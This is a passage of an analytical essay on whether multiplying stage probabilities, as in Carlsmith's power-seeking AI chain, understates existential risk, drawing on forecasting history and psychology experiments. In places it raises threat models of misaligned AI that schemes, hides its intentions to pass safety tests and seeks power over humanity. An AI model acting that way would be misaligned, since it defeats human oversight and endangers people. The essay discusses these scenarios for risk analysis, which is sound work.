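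That is 2.6 percent, or about one in 39. Bentham's Bulldog calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he doesn't find the figure reassuring. He thinks people are much more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

His first stage, that superintelligence is built, has no deadline. He told Harms that he meant any time until the very distant future, whereas Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so a fair comparison with the book leaves out his first stage. The other four multiply to 2.9 percent.

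He also pointed out that the odds of catastrophe would be only about one in three even if each of the five stages had an 80 percent chance of going wrong. Four stages remain once somebody builds superintelligence, and each would need about a 98.7 percent chance of going wrong for the probability of catastrophe to reach 95 percent. This applies the asymmetry thesis to real numbers, and it has force against anyone who accepts that the four stages are separate chances to escape. Soares evidently doesn't think of them that way, since in his own review he assigned numbers to only two claims after the arrival of APS systems.

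### A chain about arrival

In a 2023 essay, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at less than 1 percent. They were estimating when AI could do nearly all human work at or below the cost of human labour, not whether it would cause a catastrophe.

They gave a 60 percent chance to researchers inventing the necessary algorithms, 40 percent to AI learning faster than humans do, and 16 percent to the cost of running it falling below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker. They gave 60 percent to cheap, capable robots and 46 percent to a massive expansion of chip and power production. Multiplying those five gives about 1 percent. They then estimated the chances that progress would avoid being derailed by regulation (70 percent), delays that AI itself causes (90 percent), war (70 percent), pandemics (90 percent) and a severe depression (95 percent). The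 product of all ten is 0.4 percent.

The essay's estimate can't serve as an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe by 2043. An AI that could write dangerous software or design a virus might do enormous harm while it was still too expensive to replace most office workers, and before anyone had built cheap robots. Transformative AI could also arrive without causing a catastrophe. The essay is relevant to AI catastrophe mainly as an example of how small the product of ten moderate-looking probabilities can be.

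### How many steps there really are

The same argument can be divided into different numbers of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents essentially the same case as Carlsmith's in four steps: capable enough systems exist, some have misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and humanity ends up disempowered. Carlsmith also rewrote his chain with three steps. He gave 65 percent to APS systems becoming feasible, 35 percent to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones, and 20 percent to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 percent, close to the 5.1 percent he got from six steps.

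Carlsmith's three-step chain has no separate step for incentives, so a reader would not see that they affect its 35 percent. In the longer chain, strong incentives and difficult alignment together have a probability of 0.80 × 0.40, or 32 percent, once APS systems are feasible. The 35 percent is three points higher because it also covers cases where incentives are weak. This implies that Carlsmith thought alignment problems of this kind had only a 15 percent chance of arising in those cases.

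The short chain should have given the higher total, because its three claims are true whenever all six of the others are. Rounding could explain the small difference. Carlsmith also admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent, so his rewriting is a weak test of whether fewer steps would lead someone to a different answer.

He did the exercise because he knew of the criticism that long chains push estimates down. But he warned that a very short chain, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to be true. He repeated the point in a reply to a critic under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and said that no longer breaking claims into parts would not solve the problem. In the report, he suggested that people might learn more by expanding the argument into many more steps.

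More recent evidence shows that people leave steps out when they argue aloud. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two people checked the results for thirty of the speakers. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated.

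Pessimistic conclusions in this collection rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is smaller than we would expect if forecasts of doom needed much longer arguments than reassurance does. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length on this podcast. The averages cover every topic the guests discussed, including jobs, and many of the premises are undisputed facts, so the averages are a poor measure of how much doubt builds up in each argument.

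How the premises fit together matters more than their number. In one pair of arguments that Koçak and colleagues compare, Yann LeCun gives three parallel lines of support for his view that the catastrophic risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gives a single argument that depends on all its premises together. This is the contrast the critics describe, although Yampolskiy is himself making an impossibility claim, that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

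### One route or the whole risk

If the steps of a chain together guarantee a catastrophe, the total risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(every step holds) + P(catastrophe happens although some step fails)

The first term, the product of the chain's probabilities, is the probability of one route to catastrophe, so it is a lower bound on the total probability. It equals the total only if every step is necessary.

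Carlsmith claimed only that his original 5 percent was a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from AI up to 2070. A power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Somebody might, for instance, build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. That addition still leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power.

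Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance of the catastrophe Carlsmith described and a 35 to 40 percent chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he also complained that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk might bias people towards low estimates.

Bentham's Bulldog meant his 2.6 percent to cover all the risk from misalignment, but not all the risk from AI. He separately put the risk from people misusing AI at 8 percent. His total is therefore between 8 and 10.6 percent, depending on how much the two dangers overlap. Misuse, which his chain leaves out, accounts for more than three-quarters of that total. Harms thinks the stages also leave out the chance that AI gradually pushes people aside, as well as dangers nobody has thought of.

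Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the strongest claim of the three, because they presented the product of their ten step probabilities as the whole probability of transformative AI by 2043. Their figure would be too low if there were a way around even one of the steps, such as software that could do most of the valuable work without new robots. A critic who uses a chain to set an upper limit on the risk of AI catastrophe faces the same problem.

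## The multiple-stage fallacy and its critics

In early 2016, Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He thinks this method is untrustworthy because multiplying ten moderate-looking probabilities can give a tiny answer even when the event is likely. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to found, people can with enough effort use the method to make almost any claim seem unlikely, including claims that turn out to be true.

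Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes. Forecasters judge a later stage without fully assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so the product shrinks with every stage they add. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a motive to add stages.

### Donald Trump's six stages

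Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" through the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each:

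0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied that his chance of passing the other two was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent, and he went on to win it.

According to Arbital, a low probability might have been reasonable in August, but Silver's more likely mistake was about what he should believe if Trump got through the first four stages. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early states is probably stronger than he first looked, so his estimated chances in the later stages should rise.

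This mistake explains only part of the error. If Silver had kept 50 percent for each of the first four stages and used the market's 75 percent for the rest, his forecast would have been 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or 4.7 percent. He later wrote that 2 or 5 percent was too low but that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). To reach 12.5 percent, he would also have had to raise each of the first four stages from 50 to about 64 percent.

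The comparison with the market is also a little unfair to Silver. Bettors in March knew how Trump had won, by how much, and which rivals had dropped out. In August Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might pass four stages, including by narrow margins that would have left him weak. The right figure in August could therefore have been between 25 and 75 percent.

Silver did raise his estimate once he could watch the race. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his later estimates of 5 percent in September, 6 in November, about 7 in early December and 12 to 13 in early January, before anybody had voted. Even if he counted the first two stages as passed by January, a 50 percent chance at each of the other four would have given Trump only about 6 percent. So he had apparently also raised his estimate of Trump's chances in the remaining stages.

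In May 2016 Silver wrote that "we made a big mistake". Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* lists five lessons he drew, none of them about splitting the race into stages. He thought the main problem may have been that he relied on educated guesses without a statistical model, and that there were too few past nominations to justify such a low figure. He also said he had "over-learned" a lesson from the previous contest, when he criticised experts for dismissing Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Fortune (2016) notes that Silver's team had at first compared Trump to Cain.

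Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* criticises the stages themselves more harshly, saying that FiveThirtyEight "committed to a wrong path" with them. It says that by January Trump had lasted so long that the party's nomination rules favoured him, and that by early February his victory was almost inevitable. If that is right, a candidate who got through the early stages was unlikely to fail at the later ones.

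The case is weaker evidence for the complaint about compulsory stages. Yudkowsky conceded in his original post that this problem didn't seem to have played a critical role in Silver's forecast. Arbital later added that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage was unnecessary.

### How middling probabilities add up

The complaint about middling probabilities rests on arithmetic. If a person never gives any step a probability above c, the product of n probabilities can't exceed cⁿ. With ten steps and a cap of 0.8, the answer can't exceed 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, whatever the event is.

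| Highest probability the person will give | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

To conclude that a ten-step event is 90 percent likely, a person must give each step about 99 percent. That can feel reckless, particularly to people who have read that events they call 90 percent certain often happen less than 90 percent of the time. Arbital points out that the market's 75 percent chance of Trump winning the nomination must have meant something like an 80 percent chance of getting enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of surviving the convention after that. Without a market to cite, a forecaster who gave those figures would have sounded overconfident. But lowering each figure a little out of modesty can change the conclusion a lot. Lowering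 each of six steps from 95 to 90 percent lowers their product from 74 to 53 percent.

But a preference for the middle of the scale can also make an answer too high. Suppose the right probabilities for two steps are 90 and 10 percent, and a cautious person gives 80 and 20. The product should be 9 percent, but this person gets 16 percent. The habit lowers the answer when most steps are likely, and it can raise the answer a great deal when one step is nearly impossible. David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk of AI catastrophe at about one in five million, gave two of the six steps probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 percent. If he had refused to go below 10 percent on any step, his final estimate would have been 2,000 times higher.

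This matters for the asymmetry thesis because an impossibility bound is an argument for giving one step a probability near zero. A rule against extreme probabilities would exclude that argument as well as confident forecasts of doom.

### Only the inputs can be wrong

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so a critic can't refute a chain just by pointing out that it multiplies probabilities across many stages. Some people joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule is false. The product is wrong as an estimate of the whole risk only if some step has the wrong conditional probability or the event can happen without all of the steps.

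Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion. He wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning, that even Silver couldn't get away with it, and that it was "a doomed methodology". He based this verdict on two examples, Silver's forecast and a blog post by the software engineer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

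Kaufman answered within days, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said he had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps and had explained this in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only cases in which society had not already collapsed. He said he had also tried to imagine each stage properly. He thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got as far as trying would probably have very cheap computers. He had considered other routes to revival and found them negligible. He put the chance of physical revival without a simulation below 0.1 percent because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic.

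Kaufman conceded some of the criticism. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having watched three surprising things happen and then judge a fourth, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The first version of his model also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. Four such categories with a 30 percent chance each would be enough, since 1 − 0.7⁴ is about 0.76. Kaufman corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded the model as a trick for manipulating people's biases.

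Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, and before he built the model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he was not looking for a low answer either.

More broadly, Kaufman argued that two examples can't show whether the method helps or hurts. He said that thinking through the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses also often use the method to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something. They estimate the share of people who get through each step and multiply those shares, which he says works much better than guessing the final share directly.

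The comparison with sales supports the multiplication rule more than it supports forecasts about AI. A shop can count how many of the customers who reached the payment page went on to pay. Those customers have already passed every earlier step, so the count gives the right conditional probability. There are no such counts for superintelligences with the wrong goals overpowering humanity, so Carlsmith and his reviewers had to imagine each stage, which is where Yudkowsky says people go wrong.

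Not all of Yudkowsky's allies have followed his advice to avoid the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought that his own product of 77 percent was too low, probably because he had given the figures quickly without allowing for the multiple-stage fallacy, and because catastrophe could happen in ways that didn't meet all three conditions. The second reason is specific enough to examine, but the first isn't unless he says which of the three figures he would raise, and two of them are already 95 percent. Without that detail, anyone could cite the fallacy to raise any product until it matched what they already believed.

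### Did Bentham's Bulldog condition properly?

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge when he multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6 percent risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. He replied that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply, and that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He wrote that if Trump had passed the first three of Silver's stages, it would have seemed very likely that he would pass them all. He thought AI was different, because even if people built misaligned AI agents and received no early warning, it was far from guaranteed that everyone would die.

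Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but he doesn't accept that calling an estimate conditional on the earlier stages is enough to make it so. His best evidence is the third stage, the chance that researchers find better alignment methods after ordinary training has failed. Bentham's Bulldog puts this at 70 percent, partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. Harms calls this double counting, because reinforcement learning has already failed by the third stage.

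Another reason is that developers could read an AI's written reasoning and catch it scheming. Harms asks how noticing the scheme would fix the AI. The discovery might frighten people into stopping, but the chain already has separate stages for never building superintelligence and for shutting down dangerous systems.

Harms later accepted that Bentham's Bulldog may have been using "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods. That reading would weaken some of Harms's criticism of the second stage, but it makes the third stage harder to defend because more of the familiar methods would already have failed.

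He also objects to a remark that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, rather than by its details. Harms imagines someone dividing the next hundred years of living alongside superintelligence into single years. Knowing nothing special about 2093, the person gives a 99 percent chance of surviving that year. If they do this for every year, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so they have unintentionally predicted a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Imprecision that may be harmless in one estimate compounds when the estimate is used a hundred times.

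So Harms has found a real weakness in the third stage, and he has done it by examining the reasons for a particular figure. How much difference it makes is another matter. Suppose the chances of escape at the third and fourth stages fall from 70 and 60 percent to 30 percent each. The risk becomes

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.106

That is four times the original figure but still only about 11 percent. Changing the later stages cannot raise it above 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent, because Bentham's Bulldog thinks ordinary training will probably be enough. He makes that judgement near the start of the chain, where he has to imagine only that somebody has built a dangerous AI. Harms disputes it directly. He thinks today's systems look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much harm. Their disagreement is about AI and does not depend on multiplying probabilities.

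### What experiments have found

People who directly judge the probability that several events will all happen tend to overestimate it. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of two bets. One paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, compared with 50 percent for the single draw.

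Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed this result in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They suggested that people start from the 90 percent and don't adjust down far enough. They argued that the same mechanism makes people too optimistic about plans in which many things must go right. This supports Kaufman's view that spelling out the steps corrects a natural error.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The invasion and suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, yet the typical estimates were 0.47 percent and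 0.14 percent. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the longer story easier to believe.

These results are evidence against assuming that a single overall guess is correct and a lower product is mistaken. They don't test Yudkowsky's charge directly, because neither study asked people to estimate a series of conditional probabilities and multiply them. Bar-Hillel told people the probability of each draw, and the analysts judged the whole story at once. Overall guesses about long stories could therefore be too high even if products of estimated probabilities are too low.

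An experiment on imagining events comes closer. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton undergraduates about states that Bill Clinton had won or lost in the 1992 presidential election. Twenty students watched the experimenter check the result in one state on a website, then estimated the probability of the same result in another. A second group of twenty only supposed the result in the first state before making the same estimate. A third group of twenty made the estimate for the second state with no information about the first.

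Students who learned the first result gave the second an average probability of 64 percent. Students who only supposed it gave 53 percent, barely above the 51 percent from students who did neither. The two states had gone the same way in 60 percent of the pairs, so the supposing group's average was 7 points too low and the learning group's was 4 points too high. On a standard measure of error, the supposing group did about as well as someone who answered 50 percent every time.

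This is very close to the mistake Yudkowsky attributed to Silver. If supposing had the same effect on each of four later stages in a chain, lowering each stage's probability from 0.64 to 0.53, the product of the four probabilities would fall from 17 percent to 8 percent.

The other two experiments by Zhao and colleagues are weaker evidence of a consistent downward bias. They used decks of cards that each had an animal and a coloured square on one side. Some students saw half of a card and estimated the probability of what was on the other half, while others made the same estimate after only supposing that they had seen it. The average estimates were almost the same in both groups, but the students who supposed were further from the right answers. Their estimates were too close to 50 percent in one experiment, and in the other they were further from 50 percent than those of the students who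 had seen the half-card. Supposing made people less accurate in all three experiments but lowered their average estimate only in the one about elections. None of the three experiments involved a chain of more than two events.

Research on splitting up estimates has mostly concerned quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong compared people who estimated a quantity directly with people who estimated several factors and multiplied them. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse. People are certainly unsure of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a probability can't exceed 100 percent. An estimate of a quantity can be far too high or far too low, so errors in different factors may cancel out. When the true probability of a step is 98 percent, an estimate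 can be at most 2 points too high but as much as 98 points too low. Errors about nearly certain steps will therefore tend to lower the product.

That is a reason to expect low answers from some chains, but it doesn't show how often they occur. At least one writer who believes that staged estimates are systematically low has conceded that good evidence of this is missing. Such evidence would require comparing many staged forecasts with unstaged forecasts of the same events, after the outcomes are known.

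### Cutting the same event into more steps

Readers can check a particular chain without waiting for that research. They can divide the same event into more steps, estimate the new steps, and see whether the product changes. It shouldn't, because the multiplication rule gives the same answer for any number of steps.

Suppose someone gives a step a probability of 80 percent and then splits it into four smaller steps. To stay consistent, they must give the four an average of about 95 percent. If they give each one 80 percent again, the probability of the original step drops to 41 percent without any new evidence. They are choosing 80 percent out of habit, so the total will keep falling with each step they add.

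The check also works in the other direction, by merging stages. Harms asks why ordinary training and better alignment methods should be separate stages. If the first has a 70 percent chance of working, and the second has a 70 percent chance of working when the first fails, the merged stage has a 91 percent chance of working. Bentham's Bulldog could ask himself whether he is 91 percent sure that some method of alignment will work in time. If his answer were 80 percent, his estimate of the total risk would rise from 2.6 to 5.8 percent.

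The new steps have to describe the same event, because adding a requirement that the original didn't include, such as cheap robots in a forecast about dangerous software, should lower the probability. It also helps to have different people estimate each version, because one person can adjust the figures to match. Carlsmith's total barely changed when he rewrote his six steps as three, but he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

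Small mismatches between probability estimates are normal. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed people brief scenes made up of shapes and asked how probable various features were. Direct estimates of conditional probabilities didn't agree well with the ratios that define them. A total that moves up or down when the steps change may therefore show only that people are imprecise. But if Yudkowsky's charge is correct, the total will fall each time the number of steps goes up.

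When it does fall, the check doesn't show which version is right. The analysts who overestimated the chance of an invasion of Poland would have done better to break their story into parts, whereas Silver might have done better to ask directly how often early front-runners win. To choose between the versions, a forecaster has to find the step where they differ and look for evidence about it.

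## What happens to the product when steps are correlated

A forecaster can get a chain wrong by multiplying separate probabilities, each judged without assuming that the earlier steps have held. These set limits on the probability that all the steps hold, but they don't determine it.

As in any conjunctive risk model, the upper limit is the smallest of the separate probabilities. The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of failure. If each of five steps has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 25 percent, so all five hold at least 75 percent of the time. For n steps,

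P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ the smallest P(Aᵢ)

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935.

Suppose a chain has five steps, each with a probability of 0.5 on its own. The probability that all five hold can't be higher than that of any single step, which is 50 percent. It also can't be lower than the sum of the five probabilities minus 4, but here that is 2.5 − 4, which is negative, so the lower limit is 0. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent, which is correct if the steps are independent. If they aren't, 3.1 percent is at most 3.1 percentage points too high, but it could be nearly 47 points too low. There is far more room for error in that direction, though the bounds don't show that the true figure is higher.

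The upper limit also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. However closely the steps are linked, nobody can be 95 percent confident that they all hold without being at least 95 percent confident in each. Links between steps can stop doubts from accumulating, as the asymmetry thesis says they do, but can't remove the doubt about the weakest step.

### Hard worlds and easy worlds

Steps often hold or fail together because they have a common cause. For AI, this might be how hard it is to tell what a system is really aiming at. If that is very hard, training is more likely to produce the wrong goals, and people are less likely to notice before it is too late.

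Suppose that half of all possible worlds are "hard" and half are "easy". In a hard world each of the five steps has a 0.9 chance of holding, and in an easy world each has a 0.1 chance. Within either kind of world, the steps are independent. Each step still has a separate probability of 0.5, since that is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. But the probability that all five hold is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

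or 29.5 percent, more than nine times the 3.1 percent for independent steps. Nearly all of it comes from the hard worlds.

A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world this is can learn from each step that holds:

| Steps that have held so far | Probability that the world is hard | Probability that the next step holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
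| 4 | 99.98% | 90.0% |

Multiplying the five figures in the last column gives 29.5 percent again. The fifth step has a 50 percent chance of holding at the start and a 90 percent chance once the other four have held. Most of that increase comes from the first step holding, because it is nine times as likely to hold in a hard world as in an easy one.

A common cause lowers the probability instead when any one of the five events would be enough. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 percent. With hard and easy worlds, that chance falls to 70.5 percent, because in an easy world there is a 59 percent chance that none of them happens.

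A common cause therefore strengthens an argument for catastrophe that needs every step to hold, and weakens one that relies on many routes to catastrophe. Someone who defends a chain by saying that its steps are correlated can't treat the routes as independent unless they explain why the common cause affects the steps but not the routes.

### When the product is already right

The product is exact even for correlated steps if the conditional probabilities are right. In the table, the figure rises from 50 percent to 82 and then to 89 because the steps are correlated.

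Carlsmith gave conditional probabilities, so pointing out that his steps are correlated isn't by itself an objection. He gave 40 percent for step 5, that the damage grows into permanent loss of human power, on the assumption that alignment was hard and that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. A critic has to argue that he would have given a higher figure if he had fully imagined that world. Raising step 5 merely because it is correlated with step 3 would count the link twice.

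Steps can also be negatively correlated. An AI system that does something alarming while it is still weak might frighten governments into shutting similar systems down. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious early incident, and people later lose control in 20 percent of cases with such an incident and 80 percent of cases without one. The overall probability of losing control is then 50 percent. The chance of an incident followed by loss of control is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. A forecaster who treated the two steps as independent would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 25 percent.

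In this example, however, cases without an incident account for 40 of the 50 percentage points of risk. A chain that requires a visible disaster before the final loss of control would leave them out. Carlsmith's step 4 imposes this requirement, so a strong negative correlation between his steps 4 and 5 would lower the product but also make it a worse estimate of the total risk.

### Backup pumps

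Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they calculate how much backup equipment improves a reactor's safety. They call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for one shared reason. A 1988 guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the beta-factor model, a simple way to account for such failures. The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a shared cause, and that a shared cause always disables the whole group. For a first check, the guide suggests a β of 0.1 or another cautious value.

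Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps and needs only one of them, and each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If β is 0.1, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.01)³ + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth pump would barely change this, because the shared cause would disable that one too.

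The model can overestimate the risk. The guide says that real common causes don't always disable every component, and that the model tends to overestimate the risk for groups of more than about three or four. According to the NRC's current handbook, most plant operators have replaced it with models that distinguish failures of two components from failures of three or more. The handbook's preferred version estimates the proportion of each kind directly from records of past failures.

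Using different designs doesn't always prevent common-cause failures. In 1998, the seal packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The pumps had different power sources but similar parts.

Safeguards against AI could share a weakness in the same way. A system that was good at hiding its intentions might come through training with the wrong goals, pass later safety tests and give no early warning. But the value of 0.1 doesn't carry over, because engineers have decades of pump failures to learn from, while nobody has a record of safeguards failing against a superintelligence. The effect of a shared weakness also depends on how reliable each safeguard is. With five safeguards that each have a 50 percent chance of failing, a β of 0.1 raises the chance that all five fail from 3 percent to about 7 percent. The increase for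 the pumps is a thousandfold because each pump rarely fails by itself.

### Do the reviewers' answers move together?

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a higher probability for one step tended to give higher probabilities for the others. Ten reviewers gave a probability for each of his first five steps. A rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of reviewers by their answers on one step matches the ranking on another, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, with 0 meaning no relationship. It is positive for eight of the ten pairs of steps.

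The strongest correlation, about 0.83, is between step 3 (alignment is much harder than building something that looks attractive to use) and step 5 (the damage grows into permanent loss of power). The next strongest, about 0.68, is between step 2 (strong incentives to build such systems) and step 4 (they do serious damage). A broader belief could explain each correlation. Someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly has reason to doubt both that alignment will keep up and that people could recover from a disaster. Someone who thinks commercial pressure usually defeats caution might assign high probabilities to both steps 2 and 4.

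This is weak evidence that the reviewers made a mistake. There are only ten reviewers, and Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. The ten correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same five lists of numbers, and the largest of ten correlations will often look impressive by chance. Some people may also be more willing than others to give high probabilities.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that anyone had failed to condition properly. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures for steps 3 and 5 are far higher than David Thorstad's, but both could have conditioned perfectly on the earlier steps and still disagreed about how the world works. To test Yudkowsky's charge, someone would have to find out whether individual forecasters raise their figures for later steps enough when they learn that earlier ones have held. The correlations show only that reviewers who disagree about one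 step tend to disagree about others, which makes their totals more spread out than they would be if their doubts were unrelated.

### The typical world and the average world

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, Bates argued that uncertainty about each step makes a low-risk world more likely than most people think. He surveyed 42 people interested in the risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. They estimated the probabilities of six steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody eventually builds AGI. Their average answers multiply to 18.7 percent.

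Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each one, he drew a random survey answer for each of the six steps and multiplied them. About half the simulated worlds had a risk of catastrophe below 3 percent, while about 5 percent of them had a risk of 50 percent or more. So many had a low risk because a low answer affects a product more than a high one does. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent leaves that unchanged.

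His headline figure is 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the simulated risks. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so very small numbers affect it much more than they affect an ordinary average.

The figure of 1.6 percent is a poor estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For a person who doesn't know which of several worlds they live in, that probability is the ordinary average of the risks, weighted by how likely each world is. In the hard-and-easy example, the risk is 59 percent in a hard world and 0.001 percent in an easy one, so the ordinary average is 29.5 percent, while the geometric mean is about 0.24 percent. A person who offered bets at odds based on 0.24 percent would soon be ruined. Bates's own results show the same problem. If 5 percent of worlds have a risk of at least 50 percent, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall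 probability, which is more than the 1.6 percent estimate. He accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6 percent represents fair betting odds.

Bates borrowed his method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. In that problem, the average number of civilisations can mislead, because the puzzle is about the probability of seeing any. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, yet finding none would not be surprising. For AI, by contrast, the quantity Bates averages is already a probability.

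The geometric mean also depends heavily on how he treated extreme answers. He changed every 0 percent to 1 percent so that he could convert the probabilities to odds, reasoning that people who wrote 0 meant only that they were almost certain the step wouldn't happen. If he had changed one such answer to 0.1 percent instead, his headline figure would have been about 5 percent lower, although the average answer for that step would hardly have changed.

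Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Each simulated world mixes answers from different people, which removes any tendency for someone who gives one step a high probability to give another a high probability too. The average probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave his first five steps multiply to 6.6 percent, and Bates's method would approach the same average if it mixed their answers. Multiplying each reviewer's own five probabilities and then averaging the products gives 10.9 percent.

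The same thing may have happened in the survey. When Bates asked people directly for the probability of catastrophe, their average was 23.2 percent, but multiplying their average answers gave 18.7 percent. Among the self-described experts, the two figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Positive correlations between the answers would produce a gap in this direction even if every respondent was consistent.

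The geometric mean of a set of products is the same however the answers are paired, so correlation between the steps would raise the ordinary average but leave the geometric mean of 1.6 percent almost unchanged. This also weakens one of Bates's checks, in which he merged some steps, leaving four, and found that the geometric mean hardly changed. If he merged them by multiplying each person's answers, it couldn't have changed much.

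Bates is more convincing when he says that funders should try to find out which kind of world we are in. An overall risk of 20 percent could mean that every plausible view of AI implies about 20 percent, or that one view implies nearly 60 percent and two others imply almost nothing. The right policy might differ between these cases, and in the second, one good piece of evidence could change the estimate a lot. He found that the most informative question was whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. The average respondent gave a 57 percent chance that people could not, and the experts gave 76 percent.

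His "worlds" are combinations of opinions, though. When one person says 10 percent and another says 90, it doesn't follow that the true figure is equally likely to be 10 or 90. Bates acknowledges that his result depends on the survey being a good guide to reality.

### Updating on steps that have already held

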